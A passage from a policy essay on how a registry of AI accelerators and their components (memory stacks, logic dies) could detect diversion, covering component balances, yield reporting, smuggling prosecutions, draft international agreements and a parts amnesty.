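A 1% tolerance is reasonable for one shipment of memory stacks but too generous for the whole industry. On a shipment of 100,000 stacks, a discrepancy of exactly 1% would not be flagged, and it is 1,000 stacks, enough for 125 eight-stack accelerators before assembly losses. On 10 million stacks, it is 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 accelerators, which is more than the smaller of Baker's hypothetical treaty violations.

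A dishonest packager could also take just less than the threshold from every shipment. If it took 900 stacks from each of 100 shipments of 100,000, it would have enough for 11,250 accelerators.

Adding up the discrepancies over time makes it much harder to hide diversion within counting errors. Suppose that honest errors are random and typically amount to 200 stacks per shipment, in either direction. Over 100 shipments they partly cancel, and the typical total error is 200 × √100, or 2,000 stacks. A packager who took 100 stacks from each shipment would end up with 10,000, five times the typical error, though no single count would have looked unusual. The method fails if the errors all run in the same direction, for example because a machine always miscounts a certain tray, so inspectors would have to recount some trays by hand.

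The 1% threshold is too strict for an honest packager. The 100,000 stacks make 12,500 packages. If 5% of these fail, the exporter gets back 11,875 packages containing 95,000 stacks. The other 5,000 stacks are in the scrap, a discrepancy of five times the threshold. Epoch AI puts the yield of TSMC's established packaging process at 95% to 99%, so even good packagers would be at or over the threshold on nearly every shipment. At the 70% yield that Grunewald and Akula assumed for Chinese accelerators, 30,000 stacks would be missing from the returned packages.

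Exporters would soon learn to explain every red flag as assembly loss. For example, a packager that lost 3% of its packages could report 5% and steal 2,000 good stacks.

The solution is to send the failed packages back as well and count the memory in them. The exporter would then find 95,000 stacks in good packages and 5,000 in failed ones, and could apply the 1% tolerance to whatever was still missing. The packager's yield would no longer affect the balance. A plant could account for every stack even if 30% of its packages failed, and a failure rate of 1% would not rule out theft.

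### How yield can hide dies

The same problem is worse for logic dies, because foundries reject far more of them. Epoch AI estimates that 50% to 85% of the dies on an advanced wafer pass their tests, with lower yields for larger dies. At about 60 H100-sized dies per wafer, 100,000 wafers hold about 6 million dies. If the foundry reports a yield of 68% when the real figure is 70%, 120,000 working dies go unreported. Before packaging losses, that is enough for the same number of single-die accelerators, or 60,000 with two dies each.

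An outsider who knew only that the yield on 100,000 wafers was between 50% and 85% could not account for as many as 2.1 million dies. That number of wafers is not especially large, since Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used roughly 350,000 advanced wafers for AI accelerators in 2025.

An inspector can't easily tell whether a two-point difference in yield is suspicious, because yields usually improve as a factory gains experience with a design and fall when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The designer can also raise the yield by selling dies with fewer working compute blocks.

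Companies keep yields secret because others could use them to work out what each die costs to make. At Epoch AI's central estimate of $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer, a working die costs about $583 if half of the 60 candidate dies pass and $343 if 85% do. A rival that knew the yield could estimate the designer's profit margin, and other foundries would learn how well TSMC's process works.

Chipmaking is also unusually secretive. *Purer than pure* (2025) attributes this to the complexity of modern chips, which are probably the most complex mass-produced devices ever. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) cites legal research that found leading technology firms use trade-secret clauses and non-disclosure agreements to keep their suppliers silent. Participants in that study were concerned about pollution and working conditions, but the same clauses could stop a packager from showing an inspector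 its scrap records. A registry would need legal powers to override these clauses.

### Replacing trust in reported yields

An inspector can check a foundry's count of dies without knowing whether a yield of 68% is normal. If a wafer has 60 die positions, the dies from it that the foundry shipped, destroyed and still has in stock must add up to 60. The number of positions depends on the size of the die, which anyone with a finished chip can measure. Foundries would also have to account for broken wafers.

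A foundry could submit a digital fingerprint of each wafer map on the day of the test and keep the map itself. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. Inspectors could later choose wafers at random, ask for their maps and check that the fingerprints still match. They would see the yields of a few wafers but not of the whole factory.

An unedited map can still be false, because the foundry might have recorded good dies as failures from the start. Inspectors could retest a sample of rejects before anyone destroyed them. If the true yield were 70% and the foundry reported 68%, 120,000 (about 6%) of the 1.92 million reported rejects would work. Testing 37 of them at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one working die. A single good die would prove little, because even an honest foundry's tests reject some working dies,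 so inspectors would have to test several hundred to see whether the rate of wrongly rejected dies was abnormal. They would also need the designer's test program.

A camera could provide a simpler check. After the saw cuts a wafer, a machine normally picks the good dies off an adhesive film and leaves the rejects behind. A photograph of the film shows which positions are empty. If the wafer map lists 41 good dies and the film has 42 gaps, somebody took a die that the foundry had recorded as a failure.

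Identifiers let an inspector track particular parts, not just count them. If the foundry writes the wafer and position into each die's fuses, the packager can read them at final test and match each finished unit to a position on a wafer map. The inspector would then know which 700 dies were missing, and could recognise one if it turned up in an accelerator years later. HBM serial numbers allow the same check for memory. Identifiers also make it harder to fill a scrap bin with worthless dies from another source, as long as the dies are still readable.

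All of these methods need somebody on site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting the factories, without which tracking would depend on the factories' own figures.

Monitoring the exits would be of limited use. Baker describes how inspectors continuously monitored the gates of a few missile assembly plants under two US-Soviet treaties. A later treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. HBM stacks are much easier than missiles to carry out unnoticed, since a thousand of them, enough for 125 accelerators, weigh less than 200 grams without their trays. Cameras and guards should therefore also cover the rooms where staff handle loose parts.

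Confidential computation could let companies combine their figures without showing them to one another. The memory maker, packager and registry would each send encrypted records to a program that calculated the balance and released only the number of missing parts. The program could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner can't read. Scher and Thiergart suggest this technology for a different purpose, evaluating another country's AI models without exposing them. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

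No published design applies this method to chip yields. The calculation is only addition and subtraction, so the difficult part would be protecting the data. The method would make companies more willing to report, but it can't correct a false figure that a company enters, so inspectors would still have to count some of the parts.

### Epoch AI's component estimates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents something like a global component balance, built from quarterly estimates of the parts that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used.

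Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each of four companies made, multiplies by the number of parts in each model, and allows for yield losses. It estimates total supply separately, dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer, and a memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's market share. Supply that the four companies did not use goes into an "Other" category, which resembles the missing parts in a component balance.

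In the last quarter of 2024, "Other" accounted for $2.65 billion of the world's $7.5 billion in HBM, or 36%. Epoch AI links this to Chinese companies' purchases before the export control took effect. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the 7 million stacks that SemiAnalysis thinks Samsung sent to China would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and two-thirds of the unattributed amount. "Other" fell to 15% the next quarter.

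The 36% is weak evidence on its own, because the model leaves between 32% and 36% of HBM unattributed throughout 2024. The rise in the value of unattributed HBM, about $1 billion from the previous quarter, is a clearer sign, though the whole market also grew. That rise is consistent with a rush of Chinese buying, but "Other" also includes lawful purchases by other companies, stock held by suppliers, and errors in the model, so it can't show who bought the memory.

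The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates is large. Its *FAQ* says the published ranges cover the middle 90% of results from 10,000 simulations, each with different assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the cost of accelerator components in late 2025, and Digital Today reports a range of 54% to 73% once the uncertainty in every component is included. Companies don't disclose their yields, dies per wafer or packaging capacity, so Epoch AI had to estimate these too.

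Comparisons with other analysts give some idea of the actual errors.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Another estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3-nanometre wafers, first quarter of 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| TSMC 3-nanometre wafers, fourth quarter of 2025 | 400,000 | 385,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| Packaging wafers for Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Packaging wafers for Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, possibly including other customers) |
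| Nvidia's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |

Most of these are close, but analysts read the same company reports and one another's work, so they could share mistakes. Nvidia's accounts provide a stronger check. When US restrictions blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing this by Epoch AI's estimate of the H20's production cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 units, which matches other reports.

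Quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones, because they depend on when each part went into production. In the model, the four companies used 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, and in many simulations they used more than TSMC had. For the whole year, the chance that modeled use exceeds supply is close to zero for packaging and about 5% for HBM.

These estimates can reveal a very large gap, such as a registry with a fifth fewer Nvidia accelerators in a year than the wafers and memory imply, but they are far too coarse to detect the diversions that matter most. For example, one percent of the HBM sold in the last quarter of 2024 was worth $75 million. At Epoch AI's prices, that would buy 310,000 to 390,000 of the older 16-gigabyte stacks, enough for about 40,000 to 50,000 accelerators.

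Inspectors could still use the estimates to decide where to look. Baker compares this approach in nuclear inspection to pooled medical testing, in which a laboratory tests many people's samples together and tests individuals only if the result is positive. A growing "Other" category would be a reason to audit memory makers' sales, but not evidence against any particular buyer.

### What a balance cannot detect

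A component balance compares two companies' records, so it fails if the companies agree on a false figure. If a memory maker delivers 100,000 stacks but both it and the packager record 95,000, the packager can divert 5,000 without the balance showing a shortfall. License Exception HBM is especially vulnerable to this collusion because only the exporter and the packager know both numbers.

Evidence from a third party could expose collusion between two companies. An inspector could separately account for the memory maker's output, starting from its wafers, or compare payments with declared deliveries. Gaps in serial numbers would also be suspicious. But each of these records comes from a company that may be part of the scheme. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, and these suit collusion well because people at both companies would have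 to know about it.

Parts that predate the system are another gap, because the holder declares the opening stock for the first balance. A company that has 500,000 stacks and declares 400,000 can use the other 100,000 in unregistered accelerators without affecting any later balance. If it put them into registered units instead, the balance would turn negative and reveal them.

Baker recounts that the first IAEA inspections under North Korea's safeguards agreement found that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted in its opening declaration. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of past work in samples from a site, but chips leave no obvious equivalent. The best substitute would be old sales records. Memory makers could list the stacks they sold to each customer before the start date, and inspectors could ask each customer what happened to those stacks.

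Reconciling parts with registered units would be a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies and another 1.1 million to China in general. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These are finished chips, which are much easier to trace than loose dies and memory.

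An undeclared factory that makes all its own parts does not show up in the balance at all. Baker lists nuclear sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria that IAEA safeguards missed, and these were also undeclared. A secret site is easier to detect if it takes material from a declared one. For example, if nuclear waste contains less plutonium than expected, somebody may have moved the difference to a hidden plant. Similarly, a secret packaging line that used memory from a declared factory would leave a shortage in that factory's balance.

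Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory capable of making leading AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. Their argument is convincing for logic dies but weaker for packaging, which needs less advanced equipment and which several Chinese companies already do.

A registry run by the United States and its allies could miss accelerators made in China even if their production were no secret. SMIC is known to make logic dies and SJSemi to package them, but neither has to show its records to a foreign inspector. Huawei could combine their output with Chinese memory, and every balance at TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would still come to zero. If Huawei used diverted foreign memory instead, the shortage would appear in the balance of whichever packager or distributor outside China had last received the stacks.

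## Deciding how far up the supply chain to register

Registering parts earlier in the supply chain means fewer can disappear unnoticed, but each step back involves more companies, records and trade secrets. The simplest registry lists only finished accelerators. A second design adds part counts at packaging sites, so that inspectors can calculate a component balance. A third also gives every logic die and HBM stack its own entry, and the broadest adds interposers and boards.

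To compare workloads, suppose the world makes 10 million accelerators a year, each with two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and 5% of packages fail after assembly. Suppose also that 50 packaging sites each count ten kinds of part every quarter. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| Design | Gap it closes | Who has to report | Records added per year | Secrets it exposes | How it fails |
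|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished units only | Accelerators that disappear after sale | Designers, sellers and owners | 10 million | Who buys how many accelerators | It misses accelerators built from unlisted parts |
| Part counts at packaging sites | Parts that disappear inside those sites | Packagers | 2,000 balances | Packaging yields and stock levels | It misses parts sent elsewhere, and small thefts look like counting errors |
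| Identities for dies and stacks | Parts that disappear before packaging or turn up in another product | Foundries, test companies and HBM makers | 105 million | Foundry yields, memory customers and unreleased products | False alarms can swamp inspectors, and some foundries will refuse to report |
| Interposers and boards too | Orders for hardware that match no registered accelerator | Interposer makers, board makers and workshops | 22 million | Suppliers and system designs | Many small factories can ignore it |

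Keeping the records accurate would be harder than storing them. At a kilobyte each, all 137 million would fit on a laptop, but if one die or stack record in a thousand were wrong, inspectors would face about 105,000 mismatches a year, or 2,000 a week. Foundries would also have to submit about 500,000 wafer maps to account for rejected dies, if 60 dies fit on a wafer and 70% of them work.

### The case for finished units only

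A registry of finished units can start with very few companies. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that the US government could enforce registration at manufacture through two or three vendors, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers kept their chips and sold access to them through the cloud. An international registry would also have to include those designers, but the list would still be short.

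Many proposals start by registering chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement whose first phase gives each state-of-the-art chip a unique ID. Producers, sellers and resellers would then report every transfer. Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

Tracking the units after they are sold is harder. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for the United States requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. To do so, the United States would have to greatly expand its foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and allies would probably object. This difficulty remains whether or not the registry also covers parts.

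Another argument is that dies and memory stacks can't run a program until somebody packages them together. Anyone who wants to turn them into accelerators needs one of the few packagers able to do the work. If every capable packager registered each working package at final test, the registry could work without records of where the parts had been.

That argument is sound only if every capable packager takes part. Chinese packagers probably assembled more than a million Ascend packages in 2025, and they have no reason to report to a registry run by the United States and its allies.

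### What prosecuted smugglers were moving

The best evidence for a finished-unit registry comes from criminal cases, which mostly involve complete machines. In the largest, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be the end user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to show auditors. Before a US government inspection, two of them used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

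Supermicro, the manufacturer, is not a defendant. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated 12 November 2026. Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large.

In a second case, Operation Gatekeeper, Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors say workers in US warehouses covered Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". Court documents described by The Wire China show that much of the hardware was baseboards, not whole servers. Hsu's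 first purchase was 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million, or about $22,500 per accelerator if each board held eight.

Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using a supposed property company, Janford Realtor, to buy accelerators for China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that they exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s.

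Taiwan's main case also concerns servers. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people with breach of trust and document forgery on 24 August 2026, and a ninth in a related case. Those charged include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two Supermicro sales managers and the head of Albatron, a Supermicro distributor, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors' document calls the Nvidia manager the "key figure" because he authorised the release of the B300 accelerators, as reported in Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

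| Case | Hardware | Reached China or left for it | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, New York | Servers | At least $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025 | No figure |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | Mainly baseboards | Part of an intended 7,000 or so accelerators | More than $50 million in hardware and cash |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Accelerators and supercomputers | 400 A100s | Ten supercomputers and 50 H200s |
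| Keelung, Taiwan | B300 servers | 74 servers | 56 servers |

None of these cases involved loose dies or memory, so registering dies separately would have added little. A registry of finished accelerators would have listed nearly all of the hardware, though a registry of servers alone would have missed the baseboards. Whether inspectors would have noticed the diversion depends on how they checked, because a replica with the right sticker passes a label check but can't sign a cryptographic challenge.

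Still, prosecutions are a poor guide to how much of each kind of hardware smugglers divert. Investigators can trace servers through invoices, serial numbers and export declarations, but parts are harder to trace. Prosecutors have also announced no charges over the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, which were enough for at least 700,000 working Ascend 910Cs. By comparison, if an eight-accelerator server costs $300,000 to $400,000, the $510 million in the Supermicro case bought 10,000 to 14,000 accelerators, and even the full $2.5 billion would have bought no more than about 67,000.

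### The case for registering parts

If a registry misses parts, inspectors may not find the accelerators later built from them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they can't rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 would go undetected.

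They would therefore track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. They expect this to be technically sufficient today because so few companies control each step and governments could halt production as a last resort. The technical argument is persuasive, but they deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which account for most of the objections to registering parts.

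A register of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would include fewer unrelated parts than a register of advanced logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% by value of the world's HBM and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Nearly every registered HBM stack would therefore be destined for an accelerator, while a foundry would have to separate accelerator dies from those for phones, laptops and network equipment before registering them.

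Memory is also the most valuable part to steal. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 it made up 63% of an accelerator's component cost, compared with 13% to 14% for the logic dies. If a registry can identify only one kind of part individually, it should choose HBM, which has few makers and a standard for serial numbers. It would still need a computing test to catch accelerators without HBM, probably including Huawei's 950PR.

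### What the draft agreements say about parts

The most detailed treatment is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would threaten human survival. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop its development, and their draft agreement combines a register of finished chips with monitoring of parts.

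Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. It would list the chips' location, type and quantity, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the coalition's technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell their components without permission. These rules would cover written-off accelerators, which a simple registry would miss.

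Under the draft, production monitoring would begin at fabrication and cover HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is the strongest upstream rule in any of the proposals, but the draft leaves the monitoring methods and the exact definition of "relevant hardware" to an unwritten annex, so it is unclear whether inspectors would count parts or identify each one. The initial register covers chips in clusters and doesn't mention loose dies or HBM stacks.

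Other papers are less specific. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a system of totals, in which chipmakers and their suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Scher and Thiergart propose recording component transfers and keeping a shared list of countries to which exports of AI chips or their major components would require a licence from an international authority. None of these proposals estimates how many part records it would create or how many errors inspectors could handle.

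### Counting parts or identifying them

Counts at packaging sites are inexpensive and reveal some thefts that a list of finished units would miss. But they would not have caught Sophgo's dies, which never reached a participating packager. Catching such a case would also require foundries and HBM makers to report how many parts they delivered to each customer. This would add only a few thousand reports a year, but memory makers would have to disclose their customers.

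Recording each part's identity is useful when a part turns up somewhere unexpected. When TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator, TSMC had to work out whose design it was. A fused identifier that matched a foundry record could also have shown the wafer, the shipment date and the recipient. For memory recovered from a decoy processor, a serial number could lead investigators to the distributor that bought the stack. With counts alone, investigators can learn that 10,000 stacks are missing but not whether a particular stack is one of them.

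Collecting die records would put confidential business information at risk. A complete set reveals a foundry's yield, and records for sample dies could reveal a product months before its launch. Submitting only digital fingerprints of the wafer maps would help, but the remaining records would still be a valuable target for spies. An attacker who could change the records might also make a stolen die look like scrap.

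Extending registration to every interposer and board adds much less, since both are fairly easy to make and useless without dies and memory. Registering baseboards with switch chips and recording totals of interposer orders would capture most of the benefit. The rest of the 22 million records would mostly create work for honest companies.

### Industry objections

The chip industry has already opposed one attempt to control parts upstream. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much computing power many countries could import. The foundry rule had just extended the same licence requirements to wafers and dies, and the association warned that a chip's computing power would count against a country's limit each time its wafer, die or package crossed a border during production. In its example, hardware with a processing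 performance of 0.9 million, equal to about 57 H100s, counted as 2.7 million.

This is a good objection to a quota that adds up imports but a weak one to a registry, because an individual identifier refers to the same die in every country and a component balance subtracts what each site ships. The example still shows why the sum of shipment reports should not be treated as a number of accelerators.

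The association's other technical objection is harder to answer. Under the foundry rule, foundries and OSATs can't rely on the specifications of a designer that BIS hasn't approved, so they may be unable to work out how powerful its die is. A registry would have the same problem if it asked them to report "accelerator dies", so it should instead ask for facts they can measure, such as the manufacturing process, the area of the die and the number of memory stacks beside it.

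The association also complained about records of transfers between branches of the same company, and about a licence exception that covered production but not repair. BIS has since rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but a parts registry would raise both issues again. The registry could require reports only when parts leave a site.

Another objection is that customers would trust American technology less if tracking were compulsory, because it would look like an instrument of the US government. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade group, makes this argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, and adds that Chinese companies could then sell their technology as "tracking-free". He would give BIS more staff and money instead. Flynn gives no estimate of lost sales, and his organisation represents the sellers, but foreign buyers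 could reasonably object to a device in their data centre that reports to the US government.

That objection applies much more to tracking finished accelerators than to registering parts. A record that SK Hynix delivered 5,000 stacks to a packager doesn't show what a data centre in India later does with them. Registering parts therefore burdens manufacturers more but intrudes less on their customers.

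### Enforcement without a parts registry

Grunewald and Akula favour warnings, investigations and whistleblower rewards to counter memory smuggling. Congress would authorise the rewards, which would be funded by penalties on violators. They also support a BIS budget of $303 million, a 60% increase. These steps would not expose any company's yields, and BIS could begin some of them without a new treaty or law.

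Operation Gatekeeper shows how valuable a tip can be. According to The Wire China, an informant told agents in May 2025 that pallets of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China, and the agents sent in an undercover officer two days later. The relabelling crew used a group chat with 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have reported the scheme. Grunewald told The Wire China that the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart" and that BIS should be able to pay informants.

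Tips work less well when one manager quietly changes a scrap record. They also can't show how much diversion goes unreported, which a registry's designer needs to know. Grunewald and Akula's measures are a sensible first response and would still be useful alongside any of the four designs, but they can't establish that a list is complete.

### Two precedents for choosing what to register

Under paragraph 34 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, full accounting begins when uranium or other nuclear material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Before that stage, a state reports certain exports and imports of material containing uranium or thorium but doesn't have to account for every kilogram.

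A registry could copy these two levels, with simple delivery totals for early parts and full accounting later. The comparison is a weaker guide to where full accounting should start. Uranium ore needs large plants and several more steps before it is useful in a weapon, whereas tested dies and memory stacks are only one major step from an accelerator. By the nuclear logic, full accounting should start with these tested parts rather than the finished package. Uranium is also a bulk material without serial numbers and follows one main production route, while dies and memory come from different companies, so a registry has to track both.

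US firearms law treats one part of a gun, the frame or receiver, as a firearm in its own right. This part houses key firing components and carries the serial number. A 1938 law had covered any part of a gun, but Congress narrowed the definition in 1968 because controlling every small part had proved impractical. That experience is a good argument against registering every interposer and board.

Sellers later got around the narrower definition by selling kits with an almost finished frame that had no serial number. Buyers could complete the frame at home with common tools. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives extended its rules to such kits and to partly finished frames that people can readily complete. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. It rejected only the claim that the rule was invalid in every case, so owners and sellers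 can still dispute how it applies to a particular product.

An unpackaged die or a decoy processor is like an almost finished gun frame because it falls just short of the definition. The test for registering it should likewise be how readily someone could turn it into an accelerator. But a gun has one frame, while an accelerator may have two dies and eight memory stacks, and its scarcest part may fit several designs. Wafers still in production also need less attention than unfinished gun frames, because no one can finish a half-made die with a drill.

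### Choosing a design

How far up the supply chain to register should depend on the threat. If the main concern is smugglers who resell finished accelerators, registering more parts will not help much, and the money is better spent on electronic checks at data centres. If the concern is a company like Huawei building its own accelerators from foreign parts, the registry needs reports from foundries and memory makers.

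The maximum error rate for part records is the number of accelerators the registry can tolerate missing each year divided by annual production. If production is 10 million, a tolerated loss of 100,000 allows an error rate of 1%, which should be achievable with good counts. A loss of 10,000 allows only 0.1%. Packagers might manage that with careful counts, but a registry would be much safer if parts were identified individually. A limit of 1,000 accelerators, or 0.01%, would require identifying nearly every part individually and making very few mistakes in the records of scrap and repairs.

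Some loss is unavoidable. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that the ideal amount of smuggling is zero but that reaching zero would not be cost-effective. Before designing a registry, governments should decide how much loss to tolerate. Otherwise, each discovery of a missing part will seem to justify another layer of records.

The last question is who will cooperate. A detailed design is pointless if the relevant factories won't admit inspectors.

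| Main threat | Tolerated loss per year | Cooperation needed | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale of finished accelerators | Set by the number of units inspectors can check | Designers, sellers and owners | Finished units only, with electronic checks |
| Accelerators built from diverted parts | About 100,000 | Packagers, plus delivery totals from foundries and HBM makers | Part counts at packaging sites |
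| Accelerators built from diverted parts | 10,000 or fewer | Foundries and HBM makers that admit inspectors | Identities for memory stacks, then for logic dies |
| Smuggled modules joined into training systems | Set by the number of systems inspectors can check | Makers of baseboards and switch chips | Finished units, plus baseboards with switch chips |
| A country that makes all the parts itself and refuses inspection | Outside the registry's control | None available | No registry is enough; intelligence work has to fill the gap |

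A government that is unsure should start with finished units and part counts, but record the identifiers of the dies and memory stacks inside each unit from the first day. Packagers can collect these identifiers during assembly and final test, but recovering them later for millions of units would be very hard. The registry could then add entries for loose parts without starting again.

### Parts from before the start date

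Some companies will already hold unregistered parts when any register takes effect. Advance notice would let buyers stockpile more of them, as Chinese companies did with HBM in the month before the US control took effect. Grunewald and Akula conclude that governments should give as little warning as possible of future controls. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for the first register, which would give buyers four times as long as the Chinese companies had.

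A registry can give companies time to do the paperwork without giving them time to stockpile. Holders would declare the parts they had on the day the registry was announced, even if the declaration was due months later. From that day, foundries and memory makers would report every delivery. They would also preserve their sales records for, say, the previous two years, so inspectors could ask large customers what happened to the parts they bought.

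Some holders will have bought their parts illegally, and they will stay silent if declaring the parts would help convict them. US gun law is a partial model. In 1968 Congress gave owners of unregistered machine guns and certain other weapons 30 days to register them, and barred prosecutors from using the registrations as evidence of earlier offences. A parts amnesty could work the same way. Prosecutors could still bring a case with other evidence, so declaring parts would not give a smuggler immunity.

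Declared parts would then enter the component balance as opening stock. Their owners could use them in registered accelerators, sell them to another registered company or have them destroyed under supervision. After the deadline, holding undeclared parts would be a violation. Very small stocks could be exempt. Based on the 16-H100 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, the exemption could cover enough parts to build 16 accelerators, or 32 dies and 128 memory stacks in the example here. Companies would have to count the parts held by all their branches together, so that they couldn't split a large stock into exempt ones.

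An amnesty will not persuade Huawei to declare its stock to a foreign registry. The registry should instead publish high and low estimates of how many accelerators could still be made from undeclared parts, and revise them as evidence appears. Teardowns would provide some of that evidence. If every new HBM stack has an entry, the serial number of a stack found in an unregistered accelerator would show whether it was produced before or after the start date. A stack produced after that date means that somebody is still diverting memory, while an older one may come from a known stockpile.
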